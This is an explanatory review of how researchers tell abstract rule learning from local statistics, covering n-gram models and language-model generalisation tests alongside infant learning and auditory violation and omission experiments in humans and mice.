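# Testing whether language models learn abstract rules beyond local statistics

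## What separates an abstract rule from a local statistic

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and is the unit the model reads and predicts. Developers build large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, chiefly by training them on this one task with very large bodies of text. A model can predict correctly by reproducing how often a particular token followed certain others in its training text, or by applying a rule that also covers sequences that never occurred there. Researchers can't tell from a single correct answer which the model did, so they have devised experiments to separate the two. Some of the designs come from research on hearing, where the same question arises about listeners.

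### Probability, surprisal and counts

Surprisal measures how far off a prediction was. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, in bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before the next token arrives. It is the expected surprisal under the model's forecast, the sum of −p log₂ p over all candidate tokens, so it doesn't depend on which token comes next.

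The simplest language models are n-gram models, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the preceding n−1 tokens. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A bigram model (n = 2) estimates the transition probability, the probability of an item given the item just before it, by dividing the number of times *b* followed *a* by the number of times *a* occurred. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give an example from 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant guide. *Want* occurs 927 times and is followed by *to* 608 times, so the transition probability is 0.66 and the surprisal of *to* is about 0.6 bits. Longer contexts usually predict better. In their comparison on newspaper text, the average surprisal works out at 9.9 bits per word for single-word frequencies, 7.4 for bigrams and 6.8 for trigrams.

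But most possible word sequences never appear in a corpus, so their count is zero. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words with a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows 844 million different bigrams, so nearly all of them never occur. Jurafsky and Martin note that a corpus may well include *ruby* and *slippers* but not *ruby slippers*. Engineers handle unseen sequences by smoothing, which moves a little probability to them from frequent sequences, or by backing off, which uses the counts for a shorter context.

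A local statistic is any regularity that one can capture by counting specific items within a short fixed window. An abstract rule is a regularity over variables, categories or structure, so it applies even to items for which no relevant counts exist. Counts can come from the prompt, the text a user gives the model, as well as from the training data. The model's weights, the numbers inside the network, stay fixed after training, but the model can still adapt its predictions to regularities in the prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

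### What infants did with a stream of syllables

Much of the interest in how much can be learned by counting began with research on babies. In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech. Four made-up words, such as *bidaku* and *golabu*, occurred 45 times each in random order, except that no word followed itself. The speech was monotone and had no pauses, so the only cue to where a word began was the transition probability between syllables. This was 1.0 (0 bits) within a word, where each syllable was always followed by the same one, and 0.33 (1.58 bits) between words, where any of the three other words could come next.

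Afterwards, a loudspeaker repeated one three-syllable string for as long as the infant kept looking at a blinking light. Infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to strings that put the same syllables in orders absent from the stream. A second group of 24 infants had a harder comparison, between words and "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of another and so had also occurred in the stream. They too listened longer to the less predictable strings, averaging 7.60 seconds for part-words and 6.77 seconds for words.

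These differences were under a second but statistically significant, and Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, mentions dozens of confirmations across modalities, domains and species. However, each word had also occurred about three times as often as each part-word, so the infants could have produced the second result just by counting triples. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, later identified transition probability as the statistic the infants used.

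Learning to predict is enough to pick up these statistics. Rohrlich and O'Reilly (2021), in *Statistical Learning in Speech*, trained a neural network solely to predict the next brief segment of sound, first on ordinary English sentences and then on a stream of this kind. It came to predict syllables inside words better than syllables that began a new word. But the infants and the network were tested only on syllables from the stream, so the results don't show whether what either learned would apply to new syllables.

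### Five levels of sequence knowledge

In *The Neural Representation of Sequences*, Dehaene, Meyniel and colleagues (2015) divide the range from transitions to full grammars into five levels of increasing abstraction and assign each to a distinct mechanism in the brain.

| Level | What the learner stores | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transitions and timing | which item follows which, and after what delay | *da* comes after *bi* |
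| Chunks | a recurring group of neighbours as one unit | *gikoba* as a word in a stream of syllables |
| Ordinal knowledge | which item comes first, second, third, whatever the timing | *ki* is second in *ba ki do* |
| Algebraic patterns | relations between positions or categories, whatever the items | AAB fits both *totobu* and *mimika* |
| Nested trees | groups inside groups, formed by rules that can apply to their own output | *[black taxi] driver* or *black [taxi driver]* |

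Knowledge of transitions and chunks applies only to particular melodies or words and departures from them. A chunk can still become an item in a larger sequence. Saffran and Wilson (2003), in *From Syllables to Syntax*, asked whether 12-month-olds track regularities among words they have only just segmented, and Dehaene and colleagues report that the infants did learn the transition probabilities between such words. Ordinal knowledge is partly independent of the particular items. Monkeys that had learned the lists a1 a2 a3 and b1 b2 b3 were prone to answer a1 b2 a3, with an item from the wrong list in its proper position. Algebraic patterns are fully independent of the items, as when seven-month-olds who have heard AAB strings recognise the pattern in new syllables.

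Sentences like "The cars that pass this truck are red" require syntax trees. The verb *are* agrees with *cars*, and the clause between them can be any length. The sequence "this truck are" looks wrong to anyone who considers only neighbouring words.

In 2015, before large language models, Dehaene and colleagues knew of no accepted neural-network mechanism for the algebraic level, and they judged the existing proposals too limited to match human rule learning. Their other observation has held up better, that researchers apply the term "artificial grammar learning" to very different experiments, including some whose material can be learned from transitions alone.

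A learner can also go beyond transition probabilities without learning an abstract rule. In *How humans learn and represent networks*, Lynn and Bassett (2020) review experiments in which each item had four possible successors, each with probability 1/4. People still reacted more slowly when the sequence crossed from one cluster of items into another, which the equal transition probabilities cannot explain. But the clusters consisted of particular items, so knowing them would not help anyone with a new set of items.

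### A string that repeats its first token

An example small enough to work out by hand shows where counts fail. Each string has five tokens. The first is X or Y with equal probability. The next three are fillers, each chosen at random from the same ten tokens, and the last token repeats the first, as in X c a f X or Y b b d Y. The task is to predict the last token.

A bigram model predicts the ending from the third filler alone. Across the strings, a filler is followed by another filler two times in three and by X or Y one time in three. The model therefore gives the correct ending a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, a surprisal of 2.58 bits. Its entropy at that point is higher, at 3.47 bits, because most of its probability lies on ten fillers that cannot occur there. With two fillers in view, the correct ending gets a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits. With three, the ending always comes next,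 but X and Y are equally likely, so the surprisal is 1 bit. A window of four tokens includes the first one, so every context has a single continuation and the surprisal is 0 bits.

There are 2 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 such contexts, and a table of counts has entries only for those that occurred in training. For the rest, guessing evenly between X and Y gives a loss of 1 bit. Backing off to a shorter context can do worse. If the training strings included X a b c X but never Y a b c Y, a model given Y a b c drops the Y and looks up a b c, whose only recorded continuation is X. In any unseen context, counts for the three fillers can come only from strings that began with the other letter, so they favour the wrong ending. More training data can cover 2,000 contexts, but with ten fillers instead of three there would be 20 billion.

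A rule such as "after X, end with X; after Y, end with Y" ignores the fillers and gives 0 bits on all 2,000 contexts, including those missing from training. This score doesn't establish abstraction, because counting pairs of first and last tokens and skipping whatever lies between gives the same result. Such a gapped count is still a local statistic, since it concerns specific items in a window of five tokens. A string that opens with Z, a token that never opened one in training, separates the count from an abstract rule. The count has no pair for Z, but a rule over a variable, "end with whatever came first", still gives 0 bits on Z a b c Z.

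### Why the training objective does not settle it

During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes the loss as −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens), summed over every position of every sequence, which is the total surprisal up to the base of the logarithm. This sum depends only on the probabilities, not on how the model computes them. A complete table and a rule over variables therefore have the same loss, 0 bits, on the last tokens of the training strings above.

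Even on fresh strings, the difference is easy to miss because an average over whole texts can hide it. Any predictor has a loss of at least 1 bit on the first token and 3.32 bits on each filler, about 11 bits in all, while the rule reduces the loss on the ending by only 1 bit compared with an even guess.

What a network learns also depends on its architecture, among other things. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built an artificial world with two separate groups of 500 entities. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on single facts about both groups ("a's r is b") but on two-step facts ("a's r's s is c") about only one. A network with stored answers can answer some new two-step questions about that group, but only a network that can combine any two facts can answer two-step questions about the other.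 With the same corpus and the same next-token loss, a standard transformer never got above 1.2 per cent on the second group. A network that Zhang and Chen designed averaged 78 per cent at its best, but its final score ranged from 14 to 86 per cent across runs.

These results come from small models tested on two-step facts rather than sequence rules, and the standard transformer also did poorly on unseen questions about the first group, so the percentages are weak evidence about large systems. They do show that training with the same objective on the same corpus can lead to different solutions, which only the withheld questions could distinguish.

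An opposing theoretical argument is that a model that predicts text well enough must also learn the rules. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) provides terms for stating it. A distinguisher is a function that takes a document and outputs 0 or 1, for instance 1 whenever a continuation breaks some pattern that valid text obeys. If no distinguisher up to a given size can separate a model's continuations from genuine ones, the model's continuations must almost always follow every pattern that a function of that size can check. Genuine continuations here are those drawn from the distribution behind the training documents. In the example, no such document opens with Z, so a model could satisfy the condition perfectly and still produce nonsense after Z.

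### Rules as statistics over categories

This distinction assumes that rules and statistics are different things, which some psychologists deny. A rule may itself be a statistic, computed over categories instead of items. The sequence AAAAABBBBBBAA, from *Brain signatures of a multiscale process of sequence learning in humans*, shows how small the difference can be. The frequency of A is 7/13, and the probability of A after B is 1/6. The frequency of alternation is 2/12, which counts changes from one sound to the other regardless of direction, so it would be the same if the sequence were made of Cs and Ds.

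Aslin and Newport (2012) argue for a single learning mechanism, which yields knowledge of items or of rules depending on what stays constant in the input. Marcus, as well as Endress and Bonatti, argue for two, on the grounds that statistics about items a learner has heard cannot by themselves extend to items the learner has never heard. The best evidence for one mechanism is that whether learners generalise depends on the mix of examples they hear. Gerken found that infants who heard AAB strings that all ended in the same syllable did not extend the pattern to other endings, whereas infants who heard four different final syllables did. In experiments by Reeder, Newport and Aslin, adults learning an invented language freely accepted new combinations of words when the words in a category shared most of their contexts, but treated the same combinations as exceptions when they were persistently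 missing from the input.

The statistics of the input govern whether a learner generalises, but the learner may have more than item counts. To count repetitions, a learner must represent "same as the one before" separately from any particular syllable, and Aslin and Newport attribute this ability to the perceptual salience of repetition. A defender of rules could accept all these findings and say that this representation is what he meant by a rule. The two sides would still disagree about the number of mechanisms, which is hard to infer from a learner's answers.

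For experiments on language models, an operational definition is more useful: a model has an abstract rule if it applies the regularity to items for which no relevant counts exist. Relevant counts are tallies of specific tokens, including tokens separated by a gap, that could reveal the answer, whether they come from the training text or the prompt. If a prompt contains five example strings of the form Z … Z, it supplies such a count for Z, so completing a sixth correctly is little evidence of a rule. If Z never occurred in training, the model has had no chance to learn a usable representation of it, and an error may reflect that rather than a missing rule. A fair test therefore uses a token the model has seen in other positions during training.

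In an artificial corpus, the experimenter can guarantee that the counts are absent. For a large model trained on much of the web, researchers have to search the training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on the rules of invented languages and searched training corpora for phrases, answers and concepts belonging to some of those rules. The search seemed to find none. For at least about half of the rules, correct answers also took more tokens than typical English prose, a sign that they look unlike common training text. The paper grants that it is an induction to conclude from this evidence that the rules themselves are absent. The search makes verbatim recall implausible, but the models could still be using a gapped count over familiar pieces.

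## Rule violations in hearing experiments

Hearing researchers can choose every sound a listener hears in the laboratory, although they cannot look up what the listener has heard before. In a violation test, they repeat a regularity, break it at a chosen moment and measure the response. If the sound that breaks the regularity evokes a stronger response than one that follows it, the listener has learned something that distinguishes the two. Whether this is an abstract rule or a count of how often particular sounds or combinations of sounds occurred depends on which counts the listener could have learned from the sequence.

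### Two responses to an unexpected sound

Most of these experiments use electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the accompanying magnetic fields. In the classic "oddball" experiment, a rare tone (the deviant) occasionally replaces a frequent one (the standard). Researchers average the recordings over many trials and subtract the response to standards from the response to deviants. The difference is the mismatch negativity, a negative wave over the front and middle of the head that peaks 100 to 250 milliseconds after the deviant begins. *Looking for a pattern* (Herholz, Lappe and Pantev, 2009) states that this wave appears even in people who pay no attention to the sounds and cannot pick out the deviants when asked.

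The P3b is a later, positive wave over the middle and back of the head that starts at about 300 milliseconds. It belongs to a family of responses called the P300 and depends heavily on whether the listener attends to the sounds and notices the violation.

Neither response alone shows what the listener has learned. In an oddball experiment, both the deviant tone and the transition to it are rare. The deviant may even evoke a larger response without any prediction, because repetition weakens the response of neurons tuned to the frequent tone but not of those tuned to the rare one.

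### The local–global design

In 2009 Bekinschtein and colleagues published a design that varies two regularities independently, one within a few tones and the other across many trials. *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary* (Marti, Thibault and Dehaene, 2014) describes a version of it. Each trial has five tones of 50 milliseconds, one every 150 milliseconds. The first four are identical, and the fifth either repeats them (AAAAA) or differs (AAAAB). A pause separates each trial from the next. In one kind of block, 80 per cent of the trials are AAAAA and 20 per cent are AAAAB; in the other, the shares are reversed. Each block opens with a run of its more common pattern so that listeners can learn it.

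Researchers measure the local effect by comparing trials that end in a change with trials that end in a repetition, and the global effect by comparing the rare pattern in each block with the common one. The local effect is an early response in the auditory cortex, called the mismatch negativity. The global effect is a late response, called the P3b, that is spread over much of the brain. In a block of mostly AAAAB trials, the rare pattern AAAAA evokes the late response even though it contains no change.

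### What transitions and longer counts predict

In 100 trials of such a block, 80 are AAAAB and 20 are AAAAA. Each trial has four transitions, all from A, for a total of 400. B follows A in 80 of them, so P(B|A) is 80/400 = 0.2. The common ending B therefore has a surprisal of 2.32 bits, and the rare ending A has only 0.32 bits. A listener who tracks only transition probabilities would be more surprised by the common pattern than by the rare one. For a listener who counts whole patterns, the surprisal is 0.32 bits for the common ending and 2.32 bits for the rare one.

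The same arithmetic works for windows in between, if the listener counts what followed the last two or three tones of a trial.

| Preceding tones in view | P(B) at the end | Common ending B | Rare ending A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.91 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.32 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

B becomes more likely than A only given all four preceding tones. First-order transitions and somewhat longer windows therefore cannot explain the late response to the rare AAAAA, but counts of five-tone sequences explain it completely. Knowing that the fifth tone is usually B would also explain it, and that is a fact about one position and one particular tone. The result does not require a rule that would carry over to new tones.

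Whether the experiment rules out a listener who tracks only transitions depends on which trials are compared. Where AAAAA is the common pattern, P(B|A) is 20/400 = 0.05, so B has a surprisal of 4.32 bits and the final A has 0.07. Averaged over both kinds of block, the rare endings have a transition surprisal of 2.32 bits and the common endings 1.20. A listener who knew only transitions would therefore show a global effect of about 1.1 bits in the pooled comparison. Only the comparison within blocks where AAAAB is common excludes such a listener. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in general terms in *Dissecting Mismatch Negativity*, arguing that the contrast between rare and common patterns doesn't fully cancel the local signal.

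The mismatch negativity shrinks when AAAAB becomes the usual pattern. Some of this reduction would occur without any knowledge of patterns, because the surprisal of B falls from 4.32 to 2.32 bits when calculated from transitions alone. The reduction therefore doesn't by itself show that the whole pattern influences the early response.

Huang and colleagues tried to separate the influence of the transition between tones from that of the whole sequence by controlling their probabilities. Thirty people listened to three-tone sequences that ended in a repetition (xxx) or a change (xxy), and to sequences that stopped after two tones. Across four blocks, the number of xxy sequences in each 144-trial run ranged from 12 to 120. The mismatch negativity was larger in the two blocks where xxy was rare than in the two where it was common. Using a statistical method that separates overlapping signals,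 they found that the mismatch negativity had two components, one that peaked at 136 milliseconds over the centre and front of the head and another that peaked at 200 milliseconds further forward. They attribute the earlier component to the transition and the later one to the whole sequence, so on their account the mismatch negativity already contains a global signal.

The probabilities alone don't separate the local error from the global error, because the surprisal of the final y and that of the whole sequence rank the blocks alike and differ by a nearly constant amount. From the block where xxy was rarest to the one where it was most common, the transition surprisal of the final y was 5.1, 4.0, 1.7 and 1.3 bits, and the surprisal of the whole sequence was 3.6, 2.6, 0.6 and 0.3 bits. Attributing the early component to the local error and the late one to the global error therefore relies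 on the decomposition and on a mathematical model of prediction errors, which reproduced the recordings best with that assignment.

### Attention and awareness

Perez, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Auditory Event-Related “Global Effect” Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness*, restate what the 2009 experiments found about attention. The local effect occurred whether or not people attended to the sounds, even during a visual task. The global effect occurred in every healthy listener asked to count the rare patterns. Among people given no instructions, only those who could later report that there had been exceptions showed it. It disappeared when a visual task distracted people from the sounds.

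This left open whether attention is needed to learn the common pattern, to notice the exception, or both. Marti and colleagues tested this with MEG recordings from 22 people. Half first heard the common pattern while judging which of two colours occurred more often in a series of five rings. The other half heard it without distraction. In the test that followed, most trials combined tones with rings, and the rest had only tones.

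The early response, at 100 to 130 milliseconds, was the same with and without the visual task and followed the transition probabilities. The late response to rare patterns was expected to disappear during the visual task, but it appeared on trials with rings and was missing on trials with tones alone. The proportions of the two patterns may explain this. With rings, the common pattern outnumbered the rare one by seven to one. With tones alone, the experimenters had made the two equally frequent to avoid teaching the pattern on those trials. For a listener who counted the patterns separately in each context, the rare pattern would carry 3 bits of surprise and the common one 0.19 bits on trials with rings, while each would carry 1 bit on trials without. Marti and colleagues concluded that their visual task had distracted people only partly and that the listeners had learned different expectations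 for the two contexts. The late response is evidently flexible, but separate counts for trials with and without rings are enough to explain it.

The link to awareness led clinicians to use the global effect with patients who cannot communicate. Perez and colleagues found it in 80 of 309 patients. It appeared in about half of those who had already regained consciousness by behavioural criteria, in 23 per cent of those in a minimally conscious state, and in 23 per cent of those in a vegetative state. Of the survivors who showed the effect, 80 per cent were conscious six months later. But when the researchers excluded patients who were conscious at the time of the recording, the effect no longer predicted recovery (p = 0.26). They regard the effect as a sign of consciousness that behaviour has not yet revealed. The figures for vegetative patients would look the same if a brain could register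 a rare pattern without consciousness, so the patient data don't show whether the effect requires consciousness. Awareness also doesn't indicate what kind of knowledge a listener has, since people can count patterns deliberately.

### Violations of relations and patterns

Herholz and colleagues summarise several other experiments, in which the regularity is a relation between tones. In one, listeners heard tones of varying length and pitch, with the rule that a high tone followed every long one. When a low tone followed instead, it evoked a mismatch negativity, even in listeners who were unaware of the rule. Tervaniemi and colleagues found the same response when a pair of tones rose or stayed level in a series of falling pairs. Van Zuijen and colleagues played groups of four identical tones, as in AAAABBBBCCCC, and found it when a group had a fifth tone.

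A rising pair is odd only because the pairs around it fall, so the listener must register the direction of the step. This is closer to an abstract rule than anything in the local–global design. But only pairs at pitches not used earlier in the session could rule out that the listener had just counted particular pairs.

Herholz and colleagues tested whether a pattern can emerge without pauses or jumps in pitch to mark it off. They played one tone per second to ten musicians and eleven non-musicians. At least three low tones followed every high tone, after which a high and a low tone were equally likely. The most common pattern was therefore three low tones and a high one (AAAB), with a frequency of 0.5, followed by AAAAB at 0.25 and AAAAAB at 0.125. A fourth low tone in a row evoked a mismatch negativity, although it was as likely as a high tone at that point. The response was stronger in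 the nine people who reported noticing the pattern, but it also appeared in others.

Herholz and colleagues attribute the larger response to the fourth low tone to the frequencies of whole patterns, since a high tone and a low tone were equally likely after three low ones. But a count over a five-tone window predicts the same result, because the first three low tones after a high one were certain (0 bits) and the fourth was not (1 bit). An earlier experiment by the same group is better evidence that listeners use more than the recent past. In it, a wrong tone after an imagined familiar melody evoked a mismatch negativity. However, that expectation came from long-term memory of a particular tune, which is still knowledge of a particular item rather than an abstract rule.

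Pauses and tempo affect whether a B tone after a run of As evokes a mismatch negativity. Sussman and Gumenyuk repeated a short run of As ending in B, with no pause between runs. B evoked the response when the tones came every 400 milliseconds, but not when they came every 200. They concluded that at the faster rate listeners grouped the tones into a single unit, in which B was expected. In the local–global design, where a pause follows each group of five tones, B evokes the response even at a rate that fast. So depending on the experiment, either the absence or the presence of a mismatch negativity can show that the listener has learned a longer pattern.

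### Binary sequences and a language of thought

A full table of what follows what becomes harder to remember as sequences get longer, and shortcuts become more useful. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) repeatedly played people a sequence made up of two different tones and asked them to respond when a tone was wrong. They hypothesize that people compress such a sequence into a short mental program, written in an internal "language of thought".

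The proposed language has an instruction to stay on the same tone, an instruction to change to the other, and a way to repeat any group of instructions, including groups that themselves contain repetitions. The sequence AABBABABAABBABAB becomes "two pairs, then an alternation of four tones, all of it twice". A sequence's complexity is the lowest total weight of any program that produces it. Each instruction has a fixed weight, and each number of repetitions adds one unit per digit. A sequence's length therefore has little effect on its complexity. For example, AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB are equally complex because each takes two instructions and two digits.

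Planton and colleagues scored performance in milliseconds, with a penalty for errors, and predicted the score jointly from the complexity of the sequence and the transition surprisal of the wrong tone. A positive number in the table means slower or less accurate detection for each unit increase in that predictor.

| Length of sequence | Sequences | Effect of complexity | Effect of transition surprisal |
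| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 tones | 10 | +52 ms | +7 ms (not significant) |
| 12 tones | 12 | +24 ms | −43 ms |
| 8 tones | 35 | +11 ms | −32 ms |
| 6 tones | 31 | +1 ms (not significant) | −15 ms |

Complexity mattered most for the longest sequences and not at all for six-tone sequences, which people can remember without compressing them. The six-tone result excludes AAAAAA, which was so easy that including it made the effect significant. People detected violations of the transition probabilities more easily in the shorter sequences. For 16 tones, the effect of surprisal was not significant once complexity was taken into account, but the two measures were correlated, and surprisal became significant when the researchers dropped the violations that created a transition absent from the sequence. A further experiment with eight-item sequences found the complexity effect for flashes as well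 as tones.

The team also compared their program-length measure with six others, including the number and length of runs, the entropy of pairs and a standard measure from data compression. Across 77 sequences of 6, 8 and 12 tones, heard by 88 people, the program-length measure predicted performance better than any of the others. It failed conspicuously on one sequence, ABBAABABBAAB, which people found much harder than it predicted. The researchers then barred programs that split a run of identical tones, which raises the complexity of ABBAAB, the half that this sequence repeats, from 5 to 9. The revised measure predicted performance even better, but they devised it after seeing the data.

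Al Roumi and colleagues (2023) followed this up with 16-tone sequences in *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*. The 23 people in their functional MRI experiment detected violations less well in more complex sequences. Complexity accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in average sensitivity across ten sequences, and its effect remained strong when the analysis included transition surprisal. In a separate MEG experiment, people only listened, and wrong tones evoked weaker responses in more complex sequences. This effect remained after controlling for repetition, alternation and the surprisal of an ideal observer that had learned the transition probabilities from the last 100 tones.

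Al Roumi and colleagues also asked people to draw brackets around the tones they heard as groups. In two sequences that mixed pairs of identical tones with alternations, repetition was the rarest transition, so splitting at surprising transitions would have broken up the pairs, but people kept them together. Their brackets departed from the theory on ABABABAB…, which they grouped into eight AB pairs, while the theory's shortest program describes it as one long alternation.

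In MEG recordings, three As in a row evoked a violation response in a sequence of pairs (AABBAABB…) but not in a sequence of fours (AAAABBBB…). Within AABBABABAABBABAB, listeners expected pairs at one point and an alternation a second later. First-order transitions cannot explain this, but counts of longer tone sequences can. The last five tones in that sequence always determine the next one, so a table that predicts each tone from the previous five would detect every violation. Detecting violations is therefore not enough to show that listeners use a program. The evidence for a program is that difficulty rises with program length among sequences that all have 16 tones, and this evidence depends on ruling out other explanations. Both papers tested transition surprisal and several general measures of complexity, but neither tested an n-gram model with a longer context.

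Transfer to new sounds would be stronger evidence of an abstract rule. A program made of "stay" and "change" applies to any two sounds, so someone who has learned it with one pair should have an advantage with another. The violation experiments did not test this, because they taught each sequence afresh before testing it. However, Planton and colleagues cite a study by Yildirim and Jacobs in which learning to categorise visual sequences helped people categorise auditory ones, and vice versa, a benefit that counts of particular sounds could not have produced.

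### How far transition learning reaches

*Brain signatures of a multiscale process of sequence learning in humans* (Maheu and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that transition probabilities explain even late brain responses. Eighteen people heard continuous sequences made of two syllables, with one syllable every 1.4 seconds. Each block favored one syllable, alternations, repetitions, or none of these. The researchers calculated the surprisal of every sound under models that learned item frequency, alternation frequency or transition probabilities, each with a range of memory spans, and tested which model best matched the MEG signal.

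A model that tracked item frequency over the whole block best fitted responses between 60 and 130 milliseconds. From 160 to 320 milliseconds, and again from 460 to 625, the best model learned transition probabilities from recent sounds. An observation lost half its weight after about nine further sounds in the middle period and after about four in the late one. The late response in this experiment reflects the last few transitions, whereas sensitivity to whole patterns appears at that latency in the local–global design.

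The two findings are compatible. Transition probabilities were the only structure in these sequences, so tracking longer patterns would not have helped listeners, and the researchers tested no model that could learn such patterns. Maheu and colleagues also warn against equating continuous sequences with ones that pauses divide into groups. Still, their result means that a late response does not prove that a listener has learned more than transitions. Showing such learning requires a sequence in which transitions and the longer pattern predict different sounds, as in the AAAAB block.

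The brain does not pick up every transition, however. In *Not All Rules Are Equal*, Coy, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a frequent standard tone and two rare deviants. Each deviant was followed by either a copy of itself or the standard. One deviant repeated 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, so the sound after a deviant had a surprisal of either 0.32 or 2.32 bits, the same two values as in the AAAAB block. While people watched a silent film, neither the mismatch negativity nor the P3a, an earlier and more frontal relative of the P3b, differed between the likely and unlikely continuations. Both responses depended on how rare the deviants were overall. When the same people later had to press a button for deviants, the rules did affect their performance, and the effect on response times grew as the task went on.

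A short memory may partly explain the absent mismatch negativity. The first tone of a given deviant type occurred once in about 15 sounds. With the half-lives that Maheu and colleagues estimated, an observation would have lost between two thirds and nine tenths of its weight by the time the same deviant recurred. Whatever the cause, an absent mismatch negativity doesn't show that a listener can't learn the regularity.

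*Expectation is jointly shaped by global and transitional probabilities* (Luor, Dick and Holt, 2026) measured response times instead of brain activity. Online participants heard a cue tone and then a target tone, and judged whether the target was short or long. Pitch was irrelevant to the task. In one experiment, all combinations of two pitches were equally likely, and the 56 listeners were no faster when the cue and target matched. In another experiment with 50 listeners, the cue's pitch predicted the target's pitch on 75 per cent of trials, and people judged the duration faster when the target had the predicted pitch. The result was the same whether the usual target had the same pitch as the cue or the other pitch. With only two pitches, "the target matches the cue" describes exactly the same trials as two separate transitions, low to low and high to high, so only a cue at a third pitch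 could show whether anyone had learned the relation.

Luor and colleagues tested a case in which one target pitch was also more frequent overall. Its frequency and its predictability from the cue sped up responses by similar amounts, but the two benefits were not additive when they coincided. This is a reason for caution about analyses that isolate a rule by including a statistic as a separate, additive term, as the binary-sequence studies do with transition surprisal. However, Planton and colleagues tested for an interaction between surprisal and complexity in the experiments with 16, 8 and 6 tones and found no sign of one.

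## Omitted sounds as a test of expectation

A rare tone can evoke a strong response without any prediction, because repetition has not made the neurons tuned to it less responsive. As *Parallel mechanisms signal a hierarchy of sequence structure violations* explains, adaptation alone can track how often a sound occurs, because each occurrence changes the strength of a synapse or the excitability of a neuron, and the change takes time to wear off. In an omission test, the researcher leaves out an expected sound and measures the response to the gap. No new sound excites the neurons, so a response that begins when the sound was due is better evidence that the brain expected it than a response to a rare tone would be.

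A deviant tone also combines two events, an unexpected sound and the absence of an expected one. Yaron, Shiramatsu-Isoguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions*, describe these events in terms of predictive coding, the theory that the brain predicts its input and signals how the actual input differs. Input that exceeds the prediction produces a positive prediction error, and input that falls short produces a negative one, which is the only kind an omission involves.

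Silence can evoke brain activity for reasons other than expectation. Many neurons respond when a sound stops, which researchers call an offset response. A rapid series of sounds can suppress neurons, which may then recover during a longer gap. A regular rhythm can also entrain brain activity, making it rise and fall in time with the sounds, and this may continue for a while after they stop. A convincing experiment therefore compares silences that differ only in whether the listener expected them.

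### The same pause, expected and unexpected

Peters, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The representation of omitted sounds in the mouse auditory cortex*, made this comparison in awake mice, using a protein that glows more brightly when neurons are active. In the main experiment, ten mice heard identical sounds, one every 200 milliseconds. The sequence had 1,440 sounds and 200 omissions placed at random, so an omission had a probability of about 0.12, or a surprisal of 3 bits. The strongest response came from the temporal association area, which lies outside the primary auditory cortex. Activity there began to rise at about the time the missing sound was due and kept rising until the next sound. In the region that responded most, 96 per cent of cells became more active during omissions, compared with 27 per cent in the primary region.

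When one sound is missing from this sequence, the sounds before and after it start 400 milliseconds apart. Peters and colleagues also played a sequence in which sounds always start 400 milliseconds apart, so the same gap is normal. The gap and the sound before it are the same in both sequences, so any offset response should be similar. But activity in the omission-responsive region was much greater when the gap was unexpected. The difference held across five mice and in the 765 individual cells recorded from that region.

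The remaining difference between the sequences is that the faster one has twice as many sounds per second, which might suppress neurons more and leave them with more to recover from. To control for this, the researchers varied individual intervals by up to 100 milliseconds but kept the average at 200 milliseconds and the order of sounds and omissions the same. The omission response became smaller in the five mice tested (p = 0.03, one-sided). Recovery from suppression is unlikely to explain this, since the average rate had not changed. Some response remained, as expected, because the mice could still predict which sound was coming and roughly when.

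A few times, the researchers left out two sounds in a row. In all five mice tested this way, activity rose again when the second missing sound was due. An offset response should occur once, when the last sound stops, so it would not normally produce a second, correctly timed rise. Entrainment also fits the results poorly, since activity rose and fell rapidly after each sound but climbed slowly after an omission. The main omission-responsive area also did not show the weakening to repeated tones that was prominent in the primary areas.

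The slow climb is also hard to explain with simple versions of predictive coding. Each sound lasted 75 milliseconds, so an error signal that matched the missing sound should have lasted about as long. Peters and colleagues suggest that the activity adds up the mismatch over time. Yaron and colleagues, who found similarly gradual responses in rats, suggest that the activity may follow an expectation that grows as the wait continues.

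In experiments with people, a block in which every trial lacks the final sound can serve as the baseline. Chen, Yasoda‐Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically Integrating the Evidence for Different Predictive Coding Components*, recorded EEG from 37 people in a version of the local–global design. The usual pattern was four tones followed by a burst of noise. Each block began with 25 repetitions of this pattern. Of the trials that followed, 75 per cent kept the pattern, 15 per cent had a fifth tone instead of the noise, and 10 per cent had no fifth sound. In a separate block, all 125 trials stopped after four tones, so the silence was fully predictable.

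Between 440 and 520 milliseconds, the unexpected silence evoked a larger positive response over the right side of the head than the expected one did. The difference was greater in people who, in another task, more often reported hearing a tone that wasn't there. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that such people form stronger expectations.

The comparison holds the silence and the four preceding tones constant, which rules out a simple offset response, but the transition probabilities differ. In the mixed blocks, silence followed one in 40 of the tones in the first four positions, a surprisal of 5.3 bits. In the other block, it followed one in four tones, a surprisal of 2 bits. A listener who knew only what tends to follow a tone would therefore be more surprised by the silence in the mixed blocks, even without knowing that the pattern has five places.

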